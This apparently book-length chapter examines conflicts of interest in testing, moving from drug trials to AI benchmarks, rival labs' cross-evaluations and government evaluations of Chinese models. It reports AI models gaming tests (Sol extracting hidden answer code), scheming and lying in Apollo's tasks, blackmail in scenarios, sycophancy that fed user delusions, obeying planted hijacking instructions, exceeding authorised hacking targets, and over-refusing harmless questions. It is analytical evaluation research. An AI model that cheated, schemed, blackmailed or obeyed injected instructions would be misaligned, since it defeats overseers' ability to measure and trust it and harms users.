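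Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two reported one. Registration is a plausible cause, but this is a before-and-after comparison, like the buyer's estimate in the cartel case, so other changes could also explain the drop. For example, standard treatments may have become so good that new ones could add little.

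A registered plan also has no effect unless someone compares it with the publication. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2009) found discrepancies in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials. Nor does registration improve a poor design. A manufacturer can openly register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. The teams in the immigration study had submitted plans and still reached different conclusions.

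Sharing data and code lets an opponent test design choices directly, by changing an assumption and seeing how the result changes. This is how Auspurg and Brüderl discovered that four teams had in effect dropped out of Borjas and Breznau's analysis. But the shared files may leave out analyses that a researcher ran and discarded. Owners of commercial software may also refuse to share it, or set conditions that delay access until it is too late, as happened in the Hillary case.

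Opponents can also design a study together, agreeing beforehand on the method and on which results would count against each side. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested two rival theories this way. Supporters of both had agreed on the predictions, and researchers who favoured neither theory collected brain recordings from 256 people. Some results contradicted each theory. Supporters kept their theories, but they could no longer complain that a rival had picked the test.

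A joint protocol limits each side's ability to choose a design or select results that favor it, if the two sides really disagree about the question. It offers no protection where they share an interest, such as when two manufacturers both want to hide a side effect that their drugs have in common.

### Disclosing the conflict

The easiest safeguard is to disclose the conflict of interest and let people allow for it. American courts do this when they let a lawyer ask an expert witness how much she is being paid. Disclosure closes none of the four channels. It works only if readers correct for the conflict by the right amount and disclosing it doesn't make the evaluator more biased.

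*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to compare advice given with and without disclosure of the adviser's incentive. Some participants estimated the value of a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who could examine it closely. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. Of the estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates, only some knew about this incentive.

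Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, so disclosure left them worse off. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden and $14 when there was none. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and others because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

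The advisers in this experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, instead let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. When advisers had to disclose that choice, more of them refused the incentive, and their clients generally benefited. Disclosure can therefore help when evaluators can earn a living without the conflict. Auditors under Gujarat's old system didn't have that option, because every factory chose and paid its own auditor.

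## How test design changes AI results

The engineers in Gujarat could expose an invented pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. Repeating an AI test can also expose an invented score. But a tester can change a score a great deal by using a different harness, a different rule for what counts as success, or the best of several runs, and still report the result truthfully.

### Two harnesses on one day

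ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, compares each model's play with that of people, who can solve every game. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

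The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

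| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter scores average 98.3 percent and don't rise steadily with effort, so the 99.9 percent score is probably partly luck. OpenAI's launch post reports the best score at any effort level. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft the company sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent. That matches ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort.

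OpenAI had already criticised the standard harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so testing every model with the same harness can put some at a greater disadvantage than others.

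OpenAI examined the test harness because its own model had done badly. People who check only unwelcome results bias their conclusions toward the answer they want, but OpenAI's complaint about the harness was easy to test, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The score of 99.9 is more useful to a customer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features, while the 62.7 is more useful to someone comparing companies' models.

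OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside standard-harness scores of 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8 is Astra's 62.7 on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement. Astra also leads Opus 5 on that harness. But The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so the gap between 99.9 and 30.2 is weak evidence of how the models themselves differ.

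### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of Sol's time horizon, depending on how it treats the cheating attempts.

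| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The same set of runs can produce very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the tester excludes those four tasks (three out of six), and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively.

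Each rule has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly. If it counts as success, a model gets the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing days of programming. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that interval is so wide. METR had fixed its usual rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the rule to get a particular result, but it does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that how the instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

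METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how OpenAI produced those scores.

### Choosing among versions and runs

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 percent of contests between the two.

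*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests and found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images.

How much this helped is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win a little under 52 percent of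 contests.

The two estimates assume different amounts of variation in the versions' scores. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 is about 2.25 above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of only 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, assumes that all the versions are identical, so their scores differ only because of random variation in the votes. A company normally tests versions that differ, so its scores would vary more.

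But if the versions differ in quality, choosing the best also gives users a better model. LMArena makes this argument, and adds that new votes after release soon remove any gain from luck. This defence works only if the company releases the version that earned the score. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

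Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't really differ. That is why publishing only the 1,069 would mislead. Two different candidates for release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

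Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The authors disclose their role, and LMArena accepted part of the criticism. It said it would mark a company's published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

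A company can also rerun a test on a single version and keep the result it prefers. Outsiders rarely see the discarded numbers, but an internet archive saved several copies of OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra* on launch day, and Forlini compared them. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 percent and then returned to 4.2. The mathematics score reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8 to 78 percent, rose to 83, and later returned to 87.8. Other edits favoured OpenAI's competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

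OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates and that most tests vary by a few percentage points between runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to raise its scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because settings often shift in the days before a launch. A hurried launch explains the edits at least as well as deliberate selection does, because they went in both directions and OpenAI reversed the largest ones that favoured Astra.

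### When one model grades another

Many test questions have no single correct answer, and paying people to mark thousands of long replies is slow and expensive. Testers therefore often give the replies to another AI model, called the judge, with instructions for marking them.

An AI judge may give higher scores to models from its own family. A company tends to train its models on similar data and reward them for similar habits, so the judge may favour the style it was trained to produce. The judge and the model it grades may also share mistakes. If both learned the same wrong dose for a medicine, the judge will mark the error as correct.

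In the launch post, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a health test. That is the test's standard procedure, so OpenAI did not choose the judge for this comparison. Astra scored 63.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9. If GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's models by 2.5 points, that alone would account for Astra's lead, but there is no way to tell from the scores whether it did.

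To check whether AI judges favor their own company's model, a tester could have judges from OpenAI and Anthropic mark the same medical answers. Suppose OpenAI's judge gives OpenAI's model 64 and Anthropic's 60, while Anthropic's judge gives both models 61. Changing the judge then removes OpenAI's four-point lead. This doesn't show which judge is biased, so the tester would also need doctors to mark a sample of the answers.

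### Who pays for the test and who audits it

A developer can also have a stake in the test itself. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day it unveiled o3. An Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about the funding.

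A funder may learn what kind of problems are coming or see some of them early, and either could help it prepare a model, though OpenAI's funding doesn't show that o3's score was wrong. OpenAI's role was secret, so the mathematicians could not consider it when deciding whether to contribute. Since then, OpenAI's models have not always outscored competitors' models on the benchmark. In OpenAI's own table for the hardest tier, Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent, above OpenAI's Sol at 83.0 but below Astra at 97.6.

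OpenAI has also audited tests on which it competes. In 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix problems in real software. In February 2026 it dropped that test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It then examined SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

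An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete work.

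Broken tasks can make a model look worse or better than it is. The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score came from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

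Competing developers have more reason to audit tests on which their models score badly, so they may not audit the ones that make their models look good. OpenAI's audit is still fairly credible because the company described its method, others can inspect the public tasks, and the finding showed that the company's own advice had been wrong.

### Results that favour a rival

If a stake in the outcome influenced every AI score, each developer would report higher scores for its own models than a rival reports for them. There is some sign of this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives both OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for Anthropic's models. OpenAI reported 84.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 78.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic reported 88.0 and 82.7. OpenAI reported 88.0 percent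 for its own GPT-5.5, which either led Mythos 5 by almost four points or tied with it, depending on whose Mythos 5 score is used.

This resembles the antipsychotic trials, in which each manufacturer's drug tended to win the trials it funded. But the companies used different harnesses, and Anthropic probably knows better than OpenAI which settings suit Anthropic's models. Developers also usually copy rivals' scores from public leaderboards instead of running the tests themselves, according to Forlini, so OpenAI may not have produced the lower figures.

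OpenAI did not report only flattering results. In its launch table, Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1, 61.2 to 65.7, on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

Some of OpenAI's figures also hold up when an outsider repeats the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version, OpenAI reported 57.9 percent for Astra and 37.3 for Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 56 and 37. But on DeepSWE, another coding test, their results ranked the two models in opposite order. OpenAI reported 74.1 percent for Astra and 72.7 for Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured 68 and 72. Different settings could explain the reversal, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would think Astra, the new model, was better at this kind of work.

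An evaluator with no stake in who wins can also change a ranking. Within days of Astra's release, Artificial Analysis revised its index, moving to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and adding a test of office automation. Fable 5.1 had led Astra by 4.5 points, but the two tied at 53 on the revised index. OpenAI's table shows Astra ahead on both of these tests, so the revision probably helped it.

### Why safety tests are more exposed

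A developer that wants to sell a model's coding ability has every reason to elicit its best performance. But in a test of whether a model can help someone break into computer networks, a high score may require the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. Weak elicitation lowers the score, which makes the model look safer.

The effect can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a company's rule requires extra safeguards once a model solves 25 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If a better harness helped there as much as it helped Sol with puzzles, the same model could score 13 percent with one harness and be released without the safeguards, or score 38 percent with the other and need them. In a real hacking test, Sol scored 5.5 percent when OpenAI stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and 11.5 percent when it ran into fewer limits.

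Extra attempts can also raise scores. On a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. Refusals can hide an ability. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. If a tester counted those refusals as failures, the scores would be a poor measure of what someone could get from the models after finding a way around their safeguards.

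Competition is much more likely to get a mistakenly low score corrected when the score hurts sales. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because a score of 7.8 percent made its model look bad. A developer has no such reason to complain when a test understates its model's dangerous abilities. A rival might complain, but often lacks access to the tasks or to the version of the model that the developer tested.

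Alarming results can also benefit developers. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that such results can serve as advertising, since a model that could carry out a cyberattack must be very capable. He says developers encourage them through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in reports. OpenAI tried to elicit Astra's full hacking ability by testing it without its production safeguards and removing a six-hour time limit from one test. It then announced that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety policy, and in the same post advertised the model as the state of the art in cybersecurity. Developers have the strongest incentive to test weakly when a high score would bring restrictions without attracting customers.

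A developer nearly always wants its model to score low on a test for misbehaviour, and a small or easy test helps produce a low score. OpenAI reports that in one test of hacking tasks, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol. A score of zero is stronger evidence when the test has more trials. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of not misbehaving in 100 independent trials (0.97¹⁰⁰), and about a 54 percent chance in 20. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

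## What happens when rival developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called it a rare collaboration between rivals. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the results now matter mainly as evidence of how rivals behave when they test each other.

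### The terms of the exchange

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, but a tester can switch it off.

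Each company tested the other's public models through its developer API. For these tests, each relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models, so the results describe the models and not the products that customers used. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes had already received more access in 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

Each company chose its own tests from those it already used internally, and changed them as little as possible. As a result, Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work well with Anthropic's tools. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings.

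### What each company found

Anthropic relied mostly on an AI agent, built from Claude, that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations based on 250 scenarios. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily with harmful requests. They gave simulated users detailed help with making bombs and drugs and planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. Every model also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, though o3 showed the least. In the worst cases, a model at first questioned a user's apparent delusions, then encouraged them after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed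 an oncologist was poisoning them.

Bowman and colleagues conclude in their summary that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, meaning they were no more inclined to do unwanted things. The detailed results support this much more clearly for o3 than for o4-mini, which the researchers later describe as worse than Claude on many measures.

OpenAI (2025) tested other behaviours, including whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's rules above a user's requests, and whether they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with the evaluator Apollo Research on 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to break a rule and lie about it. In one task, the model learns that its research funding depends on a low test result and has the opportunity to plant bugs that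 produce one.

| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | o3 and Sonnet 4 most cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 least |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | o3 best; all the others struggled to some degree |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all perfect |
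| Obeying the developer over the user | OpenAI | Claude models best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models |
| Hallucination | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 lowest; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini highest |

Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25 percent for every model.

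OpenAI's reasoning models outscored Claude on resistance to jailbreaks, but when OpenAI checked this favourable result, it attributed most of the gap to grading errors. Its researchers read a large selection of the failures and found that the automatic grader often penalised answers that were safe but did not refuse outright. In one test, a prompt asked how a landlord could turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which advised the landlord to apply lawful criteria, such as credit history, equally to everyone.

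The hallucination results depend on how much a wrong answer should count against a model. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but Claude declined far more questions. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers 90 and gets 45 right. If each correct answer earns one point and each error costs *p* points, the scores are

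cautious: 15 − 15*p*; bold: 45 − 45*p*.

The bold model wins if *p* is below 1, and the cautious one if *p* is above 1. OpenAI reported both sides of this trade-off but singled out Claude's refusals as needing attention. It ran these tests without web search, and said the questions were almost trivial for current models that could search.

### Tests built to catch one's own models

Unlike the drug trials that favoured their sponsors, several tests in this exercise put the tester's models at a disadvantage, because the company had developed those tests to find faults in its own models.

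For the test of whether models obey the developer over the user, OpenAI's staff had searched for conversations that made particular models break their instructions, then replayed those conversations to other models. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on model A and keep only the 100 it fails. Model B also fails 100 of the 1,000, but its failures are unrelated to A's. On the selected prompts, B will fail about 10 times and A nearly every time, although the two models are equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection makes strong results for Claude unsurprising. Claude's narrow lead over o3 on this test is therefore weak evidence either that Claude was better or that OpenAI was being generous.

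The same problem makes ties hard to interpret. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, yet found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Anthropic had designed a set of scenarios around Claude's known faults, including one where a model can resort to blackmail, and found that GPT-4.1 did about as well as its Claude Sonnet models. In each case the test should have favored the other company's models, so a tie could mean that those models would have done worse on a neutral test.

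Other features of Anthropic's tests worked against OpenAI's models, or at least made their scores less reliable. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a harness built for Claude, which passed instructions about tools as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of all conversations. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of whether a model could carry out sabotage unnoticed. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how well the models could work in the harness, which did not preserve their reasoning between turns, so weak elicitation made OpenAI's models look safer. However, Anthropic ran the Claude models without extended reasoning in the simulated conversations, which may have helped o3 in the comparison.

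A second Anthropic experiment also complicates the finding about o3. Another Claude agent chose what to investigate and ran 50 investigations of each model. It mostly found ways to get harmful help from the models, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. So Anthropic's tests of the same models could put o3 ahead or not, depending on which agent ran them.

Both companies warn against precise comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenario to test o3 and o4-mini. They blackmailed in 9 percent and 1 percent of runs respectively, but Anthropic says these rates are not comparable with those of other models. It recommends treating such scenarios as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how often it does. OpenAI adds that some models' reasoning included statements that they might be in a test,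 which could have affected their behaviour.

### Why a rival might hold back

A company that finds a serious fault in a competitor's model can win customers by publicising it. But when the two companies test each other's models, the competitor can publicise the faults it finds in return. It can also refuse to relax its filters for the next exercise.

Suppose a harsh report would win the tester 10 million dollars in new business but end the exchange, and that each further round would be worth 4 million to it, partly for what it learns about its own models and partly because the rival treats it gently. If another round follows each one with probability *r*, the tester can expect *r*/(1 − *r*) more rounds. Holding back pays if

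4 × *r*/(1 − *r*) > 10,

which requires *r* to be above about 0.71. In a single exercise with no prospect of another, the tester would publish. Making such tests routine would therefore give the public more reports, but it would also give each company more reason to write them gently.

Exchanging results before publication lets each company correct the other's honest mistakes, which is the purpose Anthropic gives. It also lets each company object to a damaging finding while the wording can still change. A reader would need the earlier drafts to know whether either company raised such objections.

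The commercial stakes were probably modest, because customers were reading mostly about faults that each company could say it was already fixing. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, and used its own report to describe GPT-5's improvements in sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 and reported progress on misuse and sycophancy.

The published results are hard to explain as simple self-promotion. A company that only wanted to advertise would not have ranked a rival's o3 level with or above its own best models, or explained away its own lead on jailbreaks. The two companies also published some embarrassing findings. Anthropic included a redacted excerpt in which GPT-4.1 gave instructions for preparing a biological weapon, and it reported concerning behaviour in every model, including its own.

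It is much harder to tell an honest assessment from a restrained one. Honest companies and restrained ones could both write polite reports that find some faults on each side and conclude, as Anthropic did, that no model was "egregiously misaligned". So could companies with a shared interest in playing down a common danger, since a weakness that neither chose to test would not appear in the reports. OpenAI writes that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. That could mean OpenAI's internal testing was good, or that Anthropic avoided giving it unpleasant surprises.

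Anthropic says that it ran a selection of its strongest tests, but readers can't see how it chose them. It also withheld its scores for strategic deception and self-preservation, saying that the agent often failed to set up those scenarios properly and the judge struggled to follow them. Those problems would be a good reason to distrust the scores, but outsiders can't check for them without the transcripts, and these are also the behaviours that both companies might least want to discuss. A complete list of the tests each company ran, or a third party's results on the same models, would help to show whether Anthropic withheld the scores because they were unreliable or because it didn't want to discuss them.

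Neither company set a date for a second round. OpenAI thought standard testing software would make future rounds easier, and that government institutes were well placed to help with this. Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests so that others could run them without an agreement.

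### When a government tests another country's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American institute that tested o1, has no such relationship to protect with Chinese developers. Most of the Chinese models it evaluates are open-weight (the developer publishes the files needed to run them), so CAISI can usually test them on its own computers. It has a different conflict of interest, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and is the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models.

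CAISI published its first such evaluation, of the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Its parent agency, NIST, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised continued American leadership.

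The largest gaps were in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In agent hijacking, where an attacker plants malicious instructions in a model's work, it was 12 times as likely as the American models to obey them. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

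In an essay defending DeepSeek, Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and downloaded models, which need not send data anywhere. A company that runs the model on its own computers can reasonably discount the privacy risk. But the distinction does not rebut the findings on jailbreaks and hijacking, because a model can obey planted instructions wherever it runs. The blurring also does not prove that NIST meant to mislead.

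The choice of comparison also matters. The "U.S. models" were four models from two companies, and MeriTalk notes that xAI's Grok was not among them. The political test asked only about Chinese government narratives. Fortune (2026) describes a broader test by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. The board asked ten models from six companies, five of them American, the same political questions about five countries with restrictive speech laws. It found that American models sometimes applied foreign governments' restrictions to users outside those countries. A test that reports only how much worse the Chinese models are would give little sign of a fault that both groups share.

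The language of the questions also affects the political results. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. An average across languages would depend heavily on how many questions the testers asked in each.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

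According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and estimated that it was eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, as CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests | 92% to 95% | 96% to 97% |
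| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

The two models look equal on mathematics and science alone. CAISI instead gave equal weight to five fields, including hacking and abstract reasoning, and estimated each model's ability from how likely it was to solve tasks of different difficulty. Either choice of fields is reasonable, but each favors a different side.

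CAISI's estimate has two advantages over DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones where DeepSeek did well. Two of the benchmarks also use tasks that are not public, so a developer is less likely to have trained on the answers. But this secrecy also prevents DeepSeek from checking CAISI's work on PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The hacking score for V4 Pro is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of the hacking tasks.

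Before running its tests, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. In its next evaluation, of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used Z.ai's own recommended instructions for mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them.

That evaluation's treatment of safeguards is more questionable. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers switched off the American models' external safeguards when measuring capability, so that refusals would not lower the scores, and switched them on when measuring resistance to misuse. The Chinese models had no external safeguards in either case, because someone who downloads them gets none. Each setting suits its question, but a reader who combines the two sets of results will picture an American model as capable as the unprotected version and as safe as the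 protected one, and no such model is available to the public. CAISI discloses the settings and warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. In 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had reported that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best. The 2026 comparison used only one American model, but CAISI chose it by a stated rule based on price and performance. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. However, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did,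 and it never refused a request to develop a working cyberattack.

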